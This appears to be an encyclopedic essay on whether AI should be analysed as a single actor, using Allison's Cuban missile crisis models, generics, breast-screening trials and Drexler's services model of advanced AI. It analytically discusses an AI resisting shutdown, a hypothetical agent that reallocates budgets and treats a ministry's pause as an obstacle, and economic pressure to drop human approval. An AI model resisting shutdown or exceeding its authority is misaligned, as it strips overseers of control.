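# Whether AI should be treated as a single actor in prediction and governance

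## Two separate questions: is AI one thing, and is it an agent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that carry out tasks such as translating a letter, writing software or predicting the shape of a protein. The term covers many techniques and many products, which competing companies build and sell. In everyday speech, though, people often use "AI" as the subject of a sentence, as they would the name of a person or country. Whether that does any harm depends on two questions that are easily confused, but answering yes to one does not settle the other. The first is whether AI is one thing, meaning that all these systems are so alike or so coordinated that an analyst can treat them as a unit. The second is whether an AI system is an agent, meaning something that represents the world and acts to achieve goals.

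The statements "AI will displace junior staff", "AI will resist being switched off" and "we must regulate AI" look alike, but they depend on quite different assumptions.

The sentence about junior staff can be true even if the software has no goals and is not an actor. It comes true if enough employers find that four people with the software can do the work of six, and then advertise fewer entry-level jobs. "AI" here is shorthand for many tools with similar effects, like "machinery" in a history of weaving. Anyone who wants to check the claim should look at hiring and wages.

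By contrast, the claim "AI will resist being switched off" requires an agent, though one is enough. To literally resist a shutdown, a system must in some way represent the coming shutdown, have a goal that the shutdown would frustrate, and have some means of preventing it. A machine that keeps running only because its switch is jammed is not resisting. If one company's system resisted shutdown and a rival's did not, the claim would be true of the first system and false of the second, so the speaker would have to say which systems were meant.

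Regulation needs a subject that a statute can define well enough for a court to tell what falls under it, and people or companies who carry the duties. Legislators regulate medicines without supposing that medicines have aims or that there is only one medicine. Someone can therefore consistently expect the job losses, doubt the resistance and favour the law.

### The state as a single actor

A unitary actor is a collection that an analyst treats as one decision-maker with one set of goals. The idea is best known from theories of international relations, where analysts treat a state this way and write that "Moscow" or "Washington" wants, fears or decides things. Realists, who see world politics as a contest between self-interested states, commonly pay little attention to what goes on inside each state.

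Treating a state as a single actor is attractive because it lets a theory explain a lot with few assumptions. The standard example is the theory of Kenneth Waltz, who founded the neorealist branch of realism in 1979. *Reckless States and Realism* (2019), a critical examination of that theory, traces it to two assumptions: states are the key actors, with no higher authority above them, and their primary motive is to survive. The theory leaves out parliaments, armies and party quarrels. It also doesn't require good judgement. Waltz assumed that states often behave foolishly, which according to *Reckless States and Realism* should produce a more competitive world than the one his theory describes. A theory can therefore treat something as a single actor without assuming that it acts sensibly.

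Graham Allison spelled out the assumption that a government acts as a single rational actor in order to limit it. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) argued that government policy is made by a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors, and that analysts who write as if it were one rational mind will miss things. Allison used three different models to explain one decision, President Kennedy's naval blockade in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. The models are now known by the names in his 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*, which the outline *Allison's three models of determinants of policy* gives as rational actor, organisational process and governmental politics.

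The rational actor model treats a nation as having one set of goals, one set of perceived options and one estimate of what would follow from each option. Let c(a) be the consequences the actor expects from option a, and let U be the value it places on consequences. The actor chooses the option a that makes U(c(a)) largest. Choosing this way makes the actor rational, and having a single U and a single c makes it unified, whereas a real cabinet may have a dozen of each.

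Treating a state as a single rational actor makes it easy to predict some of its behavior without knowing about the individuals inside it. The actor becomes less likely to choose an option when the consequences get worse for it. Suppose that two nuclear powers can each retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Nuclear attack becomes less likely because it would ruin the attacker. But the same ability to retaliate makes a small conventional war more likely, because neither side expects the other to answer it with nuclear weapons.

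The model gives a neat explanation of the American blockade of Cuba. Kennedy's advisers considered six options, from doing nothing to invading. The blockade was firm without being an attack, it left the next move to the Soviet leader Khrushchev, and it meant that any clash would happen in the Caribbean, where the American navy was strongest.

The organisational process model treats a government's apparent choices as largely the output of its organisations' routines, which also determine the options leaders can choose from. Allison found several points in 1962 where these routines mattered. Officials decided on 4 October to send a reconnaissance plane over western Cuba, but the successful flight didn't take place until 14 October. During part of that interval, the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency disputed whose pilots should fly. Kennedy later speculated that he would probably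 have chosen less prudently if the photographs had reached him a week later.

The air strike is the more telling case. Most of Kennedy's advisers, and Kennedy himself, at first preferred a limited strike on the missile sites. But American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so the Air Force planned for extensive bombing, and the limited strike was dropped as an option. In the second week, someone checked more closely and found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days. Planners reclassified them as "movable", and the limited strike became an option again, but by then the blockade was in place. An explanation that mentions only American goals and Soviet threats leaves out the effect of the manuals' classification.

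The remaining model, governmental politics, explains policy as the result of bargaining among individual officials who hold different posts, want different things and have unequal power. The result may be a policy that none of them would have chosen alone.

Allison compared this to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves, and the comparison applies well to AI. An observer would naturally assume that one player is moving the pieces according to a plan. After several games, the observer might begin to suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players bargaining over every move. For a long time, the moves alone may not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

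The unitary assumption makes prediction simple, but it leads the analyst to overlook disagreement and routine within the actor, and sometimes to make a wrong forecast. American intelligence predicted a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles, which did not appear. Analysts who reasoned from Soviet goals could explain the missing missiles as a Soviet mistake, but explanations like that make the model hard to refute. Allison instead pointed out that the Soviet Ground Forces controlled the missiles until 1960 and were interested in a war in Europe. His rule of thumb for forecasting organisations was that their behaviour tomorrow will differ only slightly from their behaviour today.

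The choice of model also changes what one worries about. On the rational actor view, the danger of nuclear attack depends mainly on the balance of forces. On the organisational view, it depends more on who can physically launch a rocket and whether alert procedures make an accidental launch more likely.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of the three models, which they thought earlier critics had neglected, and concluded that the models need substantial reformulation. Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reviewed the 1999 revised edition of Allison's book and found that it neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the original's conceptual problems. The models are safer to use as a list of questions about any supposed single actor than as tested theory. Allison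 wanted to supplement the rational model and keep it for the purposes it serves. He also noted that the organisations inside a government are not monoliths either, and that how finely to divide them depends on the purpose of the analysis.

The word "AI" makes it easy to stop at the coarsest level of analysis. A state has a government with a budget and a chain of command, which is part of why "Washington decided" is often a usable summary. AI as a whole has no equivalent. At a finer level the comparison can reverse, since two copies of the same AI model are more alike than any two officials in the same ministry. We therefore need to specify what "AI" refers to before asking whether it is one actor.

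### One product, several things to count

When a company sells a coding assistant to software firms, "the AI" might mean at least five different things.

A *model* is a trained set of numerical weights, stored as a file, and any number of copies can run at once. If the company uses the same weights to draft letters and summarise contracts, the file is a general-purpose model, which suits many tasks without retraining for each.

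When four hundred programmers open the assistant, four hundred *instances* run. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and task. The instance helping a programmer in Leeds has no access to the conversation of an instance in Osaka unless someone has built a channel between them.

The *AI system* is one or more models, together with the software, tools, memory and permissions they use to act. In the coding assistant, this includes the program that fetches files from the customer's code, the tool that runs tests, and perhaps a second, smaller model that screens the output. It also includes the settings that determine whether the assistant may change live code or only suggest changes. Two customers can therefore have different systems even if their models have identical weights.

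An *AI service* is a capability that a provider offers for a bounded task. In code review, for example, the service takes a proposed change, returns comments, and is done. An *AI agent* is an AI system that someone has set up to carry out a task over many steps with tools. The same product is working as an AI agent if a firm asks it to move billing records to a new database, gives it the passwords, and leaves it to edit, test and retry over the weekend. The label describes how people have set the system up. It is a separate question whether the system has agency in the full sense, meaning that it really represents the world and pursues goals. That question has its own tests, and on most accounts the answer is a matter of degree.

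The review service and the weekend job may use the same weights, so whether the model is an agent often depends on the tools and permissions it has been given. The number of AIs likewise depends on what is being counted. The coding assistant could be one AI (the model), four hundred (the instances) or some number in between (the systems as different customers have configured them). A lawyer tracing a fault in the weights will want to count the model, while an engineer trying to find out which process deleted a table will want to count the instances.

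### Four combinations

Crossing the two questions gives four cases. "Agent" in the grid means an AI agent in the working sense just defined.

| | Not an agent | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | A protein-folding model | One long-running agent, such as the coding assistant on its weekend job |
| **Many** | The whole range of AI services on sale | A group of agents that exchange messages and share out work |

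A protein-folding model such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and predicts the protein's shape. It is one thing by any ordinary count, and it does nothing beyond that prediction. Translation, code review, fraud checks and thousands of other AI services have different owners and no common purpose. The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed picturing even very advanced AI this way. One agent working on a job over a weekend is closest to what people usually mean when they talk about AI as a single actor. In a group of communicating agents, each has its own task and context, and whether the group amounts to one actor depends on what they communicate to each other.

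Three of the cells have rough counterparts in Allison's models. The long-running agent corresponds to the rational actor, the services to organisations running their routines, and the communicating agents to officials who bargain. The match is loose because people staff the organisations, and people have goals. The comparison still helps show that an analyst can replace the single decision-maker with either many routines or many decision-makers, which lead to different expectations about what happens when somebody tries to stop the process.

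Neither axis of the grid has a sharp dividing line. An assistant that can search the web before answering falls between a service and an agent, and a change of permissions can move a product from one category to the other in an afternoon without changing its weights.

The grid is mainly useful for blocking bad inferences. One is that because there is no such thing as AI in general, nothing could resist us. The premise may well be right, but separate systems can still each be agents, and one with the wrong goal and enough access could do damage without help from the others. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a single system that has behaved like an agent, perhaps in an alarming way, has revealed the goals of AI as a whole. One system's behavior doesn't establish what goals other systems have.

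AI can also behave as one thing without being an agent. Suppose ten thousand laboratories use the same protein-folding model, and it has a systematic error for one family of proteins. All ten thousand get the same wrong shape. The copies have no goal and haven't communicated, but they can still be treated as one thing when estimating the damage. "It is only a tool" is a reasonable answer to the worry about resistance, but it doesn't show that failures will be small and scattered.

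## What the word AI covers and which claims about it can be true

The usual argument against treating AI as one thing is that the word covers systems that differ in what they can do and how they fail, so a statement that is true of one is often false of another. Most people who make this argument only want speakers to name the system they mean, but some want to drop the word altogether.

In *The myth of the monolith*, written for the Brookings Institution, Kerry and Mishra (2025) tried to map the variety of AI. They scraped the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that listed the best published scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems). They sorted more than 20,000 tasks into domains and subdomains, with the densest data after 2015. Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, account for some of these tasks, while others belong to robotics, medical diagnosis,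 game-playing and many other fields. Neural networks in all these fields learn by similar methods, but most systems for self-driving cars or medical images are still specialised models that engineers tuned for one field.

Kerry and Mishra conclude that governments should treat AI as many technologies rather than one. A system that predicts protein structures needs different tests and poses different risks from one that writes text. They want national plans to proceed sector by sector, and they worry that an agenda built around language models will crowd out investment in computer vision or robotics.

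The figure of 20,000 counts tasks, not technologies. One model can have scores on hundreds of tasks, and researchers often split a single ability into many benchmarks. The map is good evidence that people apply AI to very different problems, but it doesn't show how many separate systems they use or how heavily they use each one.

### The vehicle comparison

*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) illustrates the problem with an imaginary world where "vehicle" is the only word for cars, bicycles and spacecraft. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When engineers build a better rocket, the press reports that vehicles have become faster, and customers call their dealers to ask when the new ones will arrive.

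Narayanan and Kapoor contrast ChatGPT with the software banks use to assess loan applicants. The two differ in how they work, who uses them and how they fail. ChatGPT is generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Narayanan and Kapoor call its progress genuine, though they found the products immature and unreliable in 2024. They are much more critical of predictive AI, such as the loan software, which forecasts what people will do or what will happen to them. They think it often doesn't work at all. In one case they describe, software estimated that an 85-year-old American patient would be ready to leave care after seventeen days. On the seventeenth day she was still in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurer stopped paying anyway. This case is weak support for the general claim that "AI is unreliable", because it shows very little about chatbots. Nor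 is a good experience with a chatbot a reason to trust software that forecasts a patient's recovery.

Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who took up the comparison in a 2025 report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He thinks almost anything one says about "vehicles" in such a world will hold for only a small fraction of them. That goes a little too far, because vehicles in general need energy and sometimes hit people, and a city can usefully count how many cross a bridge without sorting them first. But a claim about speed or pollution does need a more specific word.

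### Two arguments for dropping the word

The linguist Emily Bender thinks the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) traces it to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. The computer scientist John McCarthy and his co-authors wanted to work on programming languages, neural networks, computational complexity and other problems. They needed a name that would cover all of these, appeal to funders and set the project apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Bender's list of what the label covers today is just as mixed: protein folding, chess, translation, transcription, product recommendations, face matching, text generators, and software that claims to spot criminals from photographs.

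Bender thinks that grouping different systems together as "AI" helps to sell them. If one system could predict protein structures, play chess and hold a conversation, it would seem to learn as flexibly as a person. She says these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, even where they share components.

Her history is useful, but it can't settle what the word refers to now, since a word that began as a sales pitch may later refer to something definite. The claim that every system is purpose-built is weaker. It fits a protein-folding model and a chess program, but fits badly with a general-purpose model that translates a contract, fixes a website's code and summarises a meeting using the same weights.

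Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects instead that nobody can say where AI stops and ordinary computing begins. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, called the label unscientific and "AI governance" a meaningless concept, because the applications are so numerous and so hard to tell apart from other software. His *It's just distributed computing*, published a year later, described a "digital ecosystem" with four parts: data, computing power, networks and software. He matched each of five proposals to govern AI to the parts it would have to control. He concluded that real authority over AI capabilities would require control of all four, and so of distributed computing as a whole. He also argued from three short case studies that large machine learning applications had raised the same policy concerns ever since the rise of the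 internet. He proposes regulating particular applications instead.

So for Mueller, AI governance has no object of its own. He is right that a rule about AI will usually affect chips, data and software that serve other purposes, but it doesn't follow that governing AI requires total control. A government could inspect how companies train the few largest models, which involves all three, without regulating spreadsheets or video calls. A fuzzy boundary makes it hard to classify systems near the edge, but many systems are nowhere near it, and lawmakers who define AI in a statute have to draw a line anyway.

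### Why sentences about a mixed kind mislead

Much of the confusion comes from a common kind of sentence that philosophers and linguists call a generic. "AI makes things up" is a generic, as are "ravens are black" and "ticks carry Lyme disease". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* describes generics as generalisations that carry no information about how many members of the kind have the property. For example, "ravens are black" does not answer the question of how many ravens are black.

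Generics can be true despite exceptions, but the share of exceptions they allow varies. "Ravens are black" is true although a few are white, and "ducks lay eggs" is true although only adult females lay them. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" when about one tick in a hundred does, yet they reject "humans are right-handed" when more than nine people in ten are. No single word such as "all", "most" or "some" can therefore supply the missing quantity in every case.

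A generalization with exceptions does little harm when the exceptions are rare or everybody knows what they are. People who hear that ducks lay eggs know that drakes don't. But in a mixed category such as AI, the exceptions can be whole subcategories, and the listener may not know which ones. "AI makes things up" is a fair warning to someone about to rely on a chatbot for legal citations. It doesn't help a radiologist judge software that gives each breast scan a risk score, although that software makes other kinds of errors.

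Experiments suggest that readers take generics to apply broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people short research conclusions worded as generics ("statins reduce..."), in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Participants rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to everyone. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions 0.30 points lower. Psychologists rated the generics about 0.3 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about 0.5 points lower. A specialist may therefore write "AI can do X" with limits in mind that the public doesn't infer. None of the test sentences concerned AI, so applying the result here is an extrapolation, but the effect doesn't appear specific to medicine or psychology.

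Alarming generics may need about as much evidence as other generics to seem justified. An influential theory holds instead that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" because the property is dangerous, even though few mosquitoes have it. Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) tested this theory against rivals in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* They showed students how many members of two imaginary alien groups had some feature, then asked whether a generic about one group was justified. In the final sample of 175, the share of the group with the feature accounted for about 66% of the variation in the answers. Danger made no significant difference overall, and a small one when the share was middling.

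People can evidently judge generics by the numbers when they have them, as the students did in their table of counts. But hardly anyone who reads that "AI deceives its users" has seen a count of the systems that do. Readers may instead rely on whatever picture of AI they already have, and Kaiser argues in *"AI" discourse as misinformation* that for most people this picture comes from decades of fiction. He found that American news coverage up to November 2023 mostly used plain "AI" and seldom specified generative AI or artificial general intelligence (a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks).

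### A substitution test

A simple way to test a claim about AI is to replace "AI" with a named class of system and see whether the claim is still true. The Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law does something similar. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, reports that the centre decided to stop writing "AI" and to describe the software instead. Rather than writing that employers use AI to analyse workers' emotions, it now writes that they use software whose sellers advertise it as able to label emotions from photographs and video, by a process that the sellers keep secret. The longer description makes it easier for readers to question whether the software works.

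A fair test uses at least two classes, including one that the speaker probably did not have in mind, because a speaker can make almost any claim pass by picking a favourable example. The class does not have to be a product on sale. "Systems that can work for days with access to a company's servers" also works, and a forecaster can apply it to machines that nobody has built yet.

Some of the best evidence on the claim that AI diagnoses disease better than doctors comes from the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women in a Swedish breast screening programme to AI-supported reading of their scans or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), the software was Transpara, a neural network of a type designed for images. It sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave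 the radiologists advice as they read.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures for the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per thousand with the software and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, reports stronger later results, 6.4 against 5.0 per thousand, with a 44% lower reading workload and no significant rise in false positives. The 12% fall in cancers found between screening rounds was not statistically significant.

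The trial supports the claim that radiologists working with Transpara found more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. Doctors were on both sides of the comparison, so it does not show that Transpara is "better than doctors". It also provides no support for claims about a chatbot that suggests diagnoses from a description of symptoms. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats image reading separately from open-ended reasoning, where a clinician has to turn untidy information into a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy.

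"AI for reading mammograms", by contrast, seems to be a class that supports general statements fairly well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares several systems on Norwegian screening data. It measures the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen scan with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Three commercial systems and one in-house model all scored between 0.921 and 0.928, so someone who knew one of these results could have predicted the others.

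The claim that AI is improving fast is true of text and image generators but not of AI in general. In the same research, version 2.1 of one commercial model gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for version 1.7. For cancers that screening had missed and that appeared later, the two versions performed about the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The researchers suggest that such software, used on its own, may be close to the limit of its accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor see rapid progress in generative AI but don't expect predictive AI to get much better, because they think many of its flaws are inherent. For instance, forecasts of what a defendant will do leave out remorse, a wrongful arrest and other things that the data don't record. Progress in chatbots is therefore not good evidence that the scanning software a hospital might buy has improved as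 well.

A third claim is that AI exaggerates research findings. Peters and colleagues asked people and two chatbots the same questions, collecting fifty sets of answers from each chatbot. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generic conclusions as more widely applicable than laypeople did, by about 0.25 and 0.53 points respectively. Asked for the best way to word a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic.

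The claim "These two chatbots read findings more broadly than the public does" holds for both chatbots. "Chatbots prefer overconfident wording" holds for only one of them, so even this fairly narrow class is too broad for the claim. Later models may answer differently. The claim can't be true or false of Transpara, because that software doesn't write summaries.

The fourth claim is that AI is taking entry-level jobs. Kerry and Mishra mention labour market reports suggesting that junior programmers are among the first to feel pressure from generative AI. The claim is plausible but tentative if it is narrowed to say that code-generating models are taking junior programming jobs. Companies' use of AI in other kinds of work does not show that it is taking jobs there. A McKinsey survey that Kerry and Mishra cite found that the most common business use was marketing support, but the signs of pressure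 on jobs came from software engineering.

The jobs claim changes again when the mammography software is substituted for "AI". Transpara cut reading work by 44%, a large saving of skilled labour, but the trial measured workload and cancers, not employment. A hospital could respond by hiring fewer radiologists or by having its current staff clear the backlog. As a general statement, the jobs claim fails the test. Unlike the claim about diagnosis, however, it may also be a statement about a total, in which case this is the wrong test for it.

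### When a broad claim is still a good one

Few economists object to the sentence "electricity changed factory work", although electricity powers machines as different as cranes and kettles. Like the claim about jobs, the sentence describes the combined effect of many separate things, and it can be true without electricity being a single actor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes generalisations about the members of a kind from statements about the kind itself. "Dinosaurs are extinct" is true, although no individual dinosaur could be extinct. "AI is spreading through business" is also a statement about a kind, so replacing "AI" with the name of a single system, such as Transpara, would change what is being claimed. The right way to check the statement is to count the businesses that use AI.

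The sum can be written out. Suppose there are k classes of AI system. Let nᵢ be the amount of use that class i gets, and eᵢ the average effect of one unit of that use on the number of jobs. Ignoring effects of one class on another, the total effect is

T = n₁e₁ + n₂e₂ + … + nₖeₖ.

T can be large and negative even if e is zero for nearly every class. Suppose code generators eliminate 50,000 junior jobs and no other class has any effect. "AI has eliminated 50,000 jobs" is then true, but "AI tools destroy jobs" would mislead anyone thinking of buying a translation service. Next year's total depends on which classes people use more, so a forecaster who extends this year's total forward assumes that the mix will stay the same.

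Chatham House complains that government strategies compare AI to electricity to suggest boundless potential, and so give expected benefits the same weight as harms for which there is already evidence. A claim about a total avoids this problem only if someone has measured the total.

A more serious reply to the umbrella-term argument is that the category is becoming less mixed, and some of the evidence comes from Kerry and Mishra's own work. They report that generative tools are rapidly taking over work that specialised systems used to do, such as facial recognition, medical imaging and fraud detection. A customer service chatbot may now use a generative model to sort requests, look up answers and tailor the reply, where a company would once have needed separate models. In the survey they cite, the gap between the share of companies using generative AI and the share using any AI shrank from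 22 percentage points in 2023 to 7 in 2024.

Kerry and Mishra nonetheless still treat AI as many systems. They describe generative AI as a front layer through which people reach specialised systems that still do the underlying work. This is hard to reconcile with their remark about absorption, and the difference has practical consequences. If a bank's chatbot merely passes each payment to a separate fraud model, a flaw in the chatbot's model might garble the explanation a customer receives, but the fraud check would still work. If the general-purpose model has replaced the fraud model, the same flaw can let fraud through, at this bank and at any other that made the same change. Both arrangements exist, and the survey figures can't show which is more common, because a company counts as a user of generative AI either way.

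Where one model has taken over the work of separate, purpose-built systems, Bender's description of AI as a set of such systems no longer fits. Mueller's advice to regulate by application also becomes less adequate by itself, since hundreds of applications may use one model and inherit its faults. Many products already run on a small number of models from a few companies, and those models depend on similar chips. Broad claims about these shared components can be quite accurate, such as "a change to this model will affect every product that relies on it" or, at least for the large models that need the chips, "a shortage of these chips will slow AI development". Separately trained models may also share errors, which would widen the range of accurate broad claims.

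Broad statements about AI can be true when they report a measured total or trace an effect through a component that AI systems share. Statements about what AI can do, how reliable it is or how fast it is improving are too broad and need to specify a class of AI systems. "AI will resist being switched off" is also too broad, because it could be true only of particular systems.

The spread of general-purpose models makes the test harder to apply. "General-purpose model" is a named class, but it covers translation, fraud checks and weekend coding jobs, so a claim about it can be almost as vague as a claim about AI. To make a testable claim, a speaker has to name the model, its task and its permissions.

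## Advanced AI as a collection of services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that AI need not become a single, very capable agent, though it may seem to be heading that way if one general-purpose model can do the work of many separate products. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that AI may come to far surpass people at every kind of intellectual work, which is roughly what "superintelligence" means. But he thought people could have all of that ability in the form of services, each performing a bounded task for a client. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services.

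Drexler was responding to a picture of advanced AI best known from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a machine acts on the world as a single rational agent. That agent closely resembles Allison's rational actor, which ranks outcomes with a single function U. He objects that the rational agent began as an idealised human decision-maker, so people who apply the idea to AI bring in assumptions about humans without noticing.

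A single utility function U may not describe the choices of a system of services, even if each service has one. Suppose three services rank building sites A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the system chooses between each pair by majority vote, no U can describe its choices, because U would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A). This happens only because the services disagree, and three copies with the same ranking would choose just as one does.

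Drexler warned in 2019 that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and in 2023 he wrote that he meant his model to add to existing concerns about agents, not to replace them. His January 2026 essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". On this view, intelligence has no plans of its own, so the important question is what people will do with AI.

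### One vaccine plant, designed two ways

Suppose a health ministry wants a plant that can make fifty million doses of vaccine a year, built within four years on a fixed budget.

The ministry could give the whole project to one AI agent, along with a bank account, an email address and authority to sign contracts. The agent surveys sites, picks one, draws up the layout, orders equipment and files the permit applications. In month fourteen, the supplier of the filling machines goes bankrupt. The agent finds another supplier, redesigns the filling hall around the new machines, and covers the extra cost from the cold storage budget. The ministry learns of these changes from the agent's progress report. If the ministry now wants to pause the project, the pause is an obstacle to the goal it gave the agent, much as the bankruptcy was.

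The ministry could instead ask three design services for competing proposals. Each gets the same brief, a fixed amount of computing and one week, then stops. Other services check the proposals for faults, one looking at the airflow between clean rooms, another at the costs, and another at the flood records for each site. Officials choose a proposal, with an advisory service to explain the trade-offs. A purchasing service can then place orders, but only from an approved list and up to a set limit. A monitoring service compares deliveries with the plan and reports directly to the ministry.

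When the supplier goes bankrupt, the purchasing service has no authority to redesign the hall. The monitor reports the missing machines, the design services propose alternatives, and officials choose again. The ministry can pause the project by not issuing the next task.

Drexler thinks people should use very capable AI as a collection of services, and he points out that they already organise large projects in much the same way. Human institutions have sent spacecraft to the Moon although nobody involved understood the whole project. Delegation, review and accountability make such an arrangement reliable even if some of its members are unreliable.

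The second arrangement takes more of the officials' time, and information can be lost at every handover. The ministry could miss a good site because its brief described the land wrongly, much as Kennedy lost the option of a limited air strike because of a label in a manual.

### AI research without a self-improving agent

In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could design still better ones, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Many later writers imagined this happening through one system rewriting itself. Drexler accepts that an intelligence explosion could happen but rejects the idea that it would come from a single self-rewriting system.

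His argument starts from an assumption his opponents share, that AI will eventually be able to do any task people do. Those tasks include the work of AI research, such as designing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips. AI can therefore take over this work one task at a time, and each task it takes over speeds up the rest. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything, and the research process improves without any system having to modify itself. In 2017, researchers were already using automated search to find better network designs, though people still had to decide what the search should cover.

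This shows that a self-improving agent is unnecessary, but not that people will stay in charge of the process. Matthew Barnett, who broadly defends Drexler on this point, expects AI to help researchers at first and gradually make people obsolete in the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and one of Drexler's critics, agreed in 2023 that AI was then only assisting researchers, but expected AI systems to do more and more of the improvement themselves.

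Drexler argues that people can set the direction of research and monitor the results without approving every experiment, and reserve closer supervision for systems that will act in the world. That division is harder to make with general-purpose models. When a company trains a better model, the model is both a research result and a potential product, and the company's own engineers may start using it before anyone outside has tested it.

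### General ability from separate parts

Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A single person has this ability, but Drexler thinks a collection of services can equally have it, provided that some of them build new services. If a client asks for something that no existing service can do, one service works out what the client wants, and others design, train and test a new system that adds this capability to the collection.

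*Book Review*, a 2019 Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, explains the idea by analogy with machines. A human body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than a body can. Alexander saw no reason to write a single AI that both translated languages and played Go.

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, and companies went on to build general-purpose models instead. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (Barnett, 2023) argues that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Barnett had understood the report to describe engineers training a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this.

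Kokotajlo thought this was too kind. In the discussion under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, he argued that AI was moving towards one huge system that acts as a unit. He said that all copies of ChatGPT had the same memories and, so far as they had values at all, nearly the same values, and that they had no factions and no reason to form any. Drexler had described a modular world in which people combine AI services much as they combine products from different businesses, but Kokotajlo wrote, "Instead we have three big labs with three big foundation models."

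Barnett replied that copies with identical weights do not automatically act together. Their values vary somewhat with the prompt, and GPT-4 was a bounded service that did not plot with other instances of itself. He added that human assistants can also do almost anything, yet human work is still divided into jobs.

Drexler's own reply in 2023 was similar. He conceded that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models weakened his claim that a single general system would be more complicated to build. But he thought general ability makes specialisation easier, since a developer can fit one model to a narrow role with extra training or just a prompt.

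Both sides have a point, because one is counting roles and the other models. The vaccine plant can have separate designers, critics and monitors even if they are all the same model with different prompts, and the limits on spending and authority still hold. But with a single model, the ministry loses the disagreement between parts that made the three-site example work, and Drexler's case for safety relies on that disagreement as well as on the limits.

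General-purpose models support Drexler's reply to an objection from Alexander. Alexander noted that some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to require common sense drawn from many fields. Drexler replied that a system could have such broad knowledge and still only provide a service. A chatbot that answers a question about farming, then one about ballistics, and then stops is fairly good evidence that he was right.

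### The pressure to build agents

In Drexler's model, agents are one kind of product among others. The collection of services can build an agent when a client needs one, for example to drive a car, but it doesn't need an agent at its centre. Drexler argued in 2019 that a general-purpose agent with broad powers would offer no compelling value, because services could already do whatever people wanted from it.

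Gwern Branwen had argued the opposite three years earlier, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was criticizing a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. A map program calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action and leave the action to people.

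Branwen's economic objection is that people are slow. Let h be the share of a process's time that goes on human approval, and suppose that AI makes everything else s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s),

which can never exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. Branwen's example is automated trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the firm can at best double its speed, while a rival without an overseer has no such limit. The better the AI gets, the more the human costs. He also thinks that people who mostly approve a machine's choices lose the skill to correct them, so they end up adding delay without adding much safety.

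How strong this is depends on h. Officials' decisions might take up a twentieth of the vaccine plant's four-year schedule, with most of the rest spent pouring concrete and installing equipment. The ministry would gain little by removing the officials. But if AI could do the entire design in an afternoon, two weeks of official review would take up nearly all of the design phase, and a rival country that skipped the review would have its drawings much sooner.

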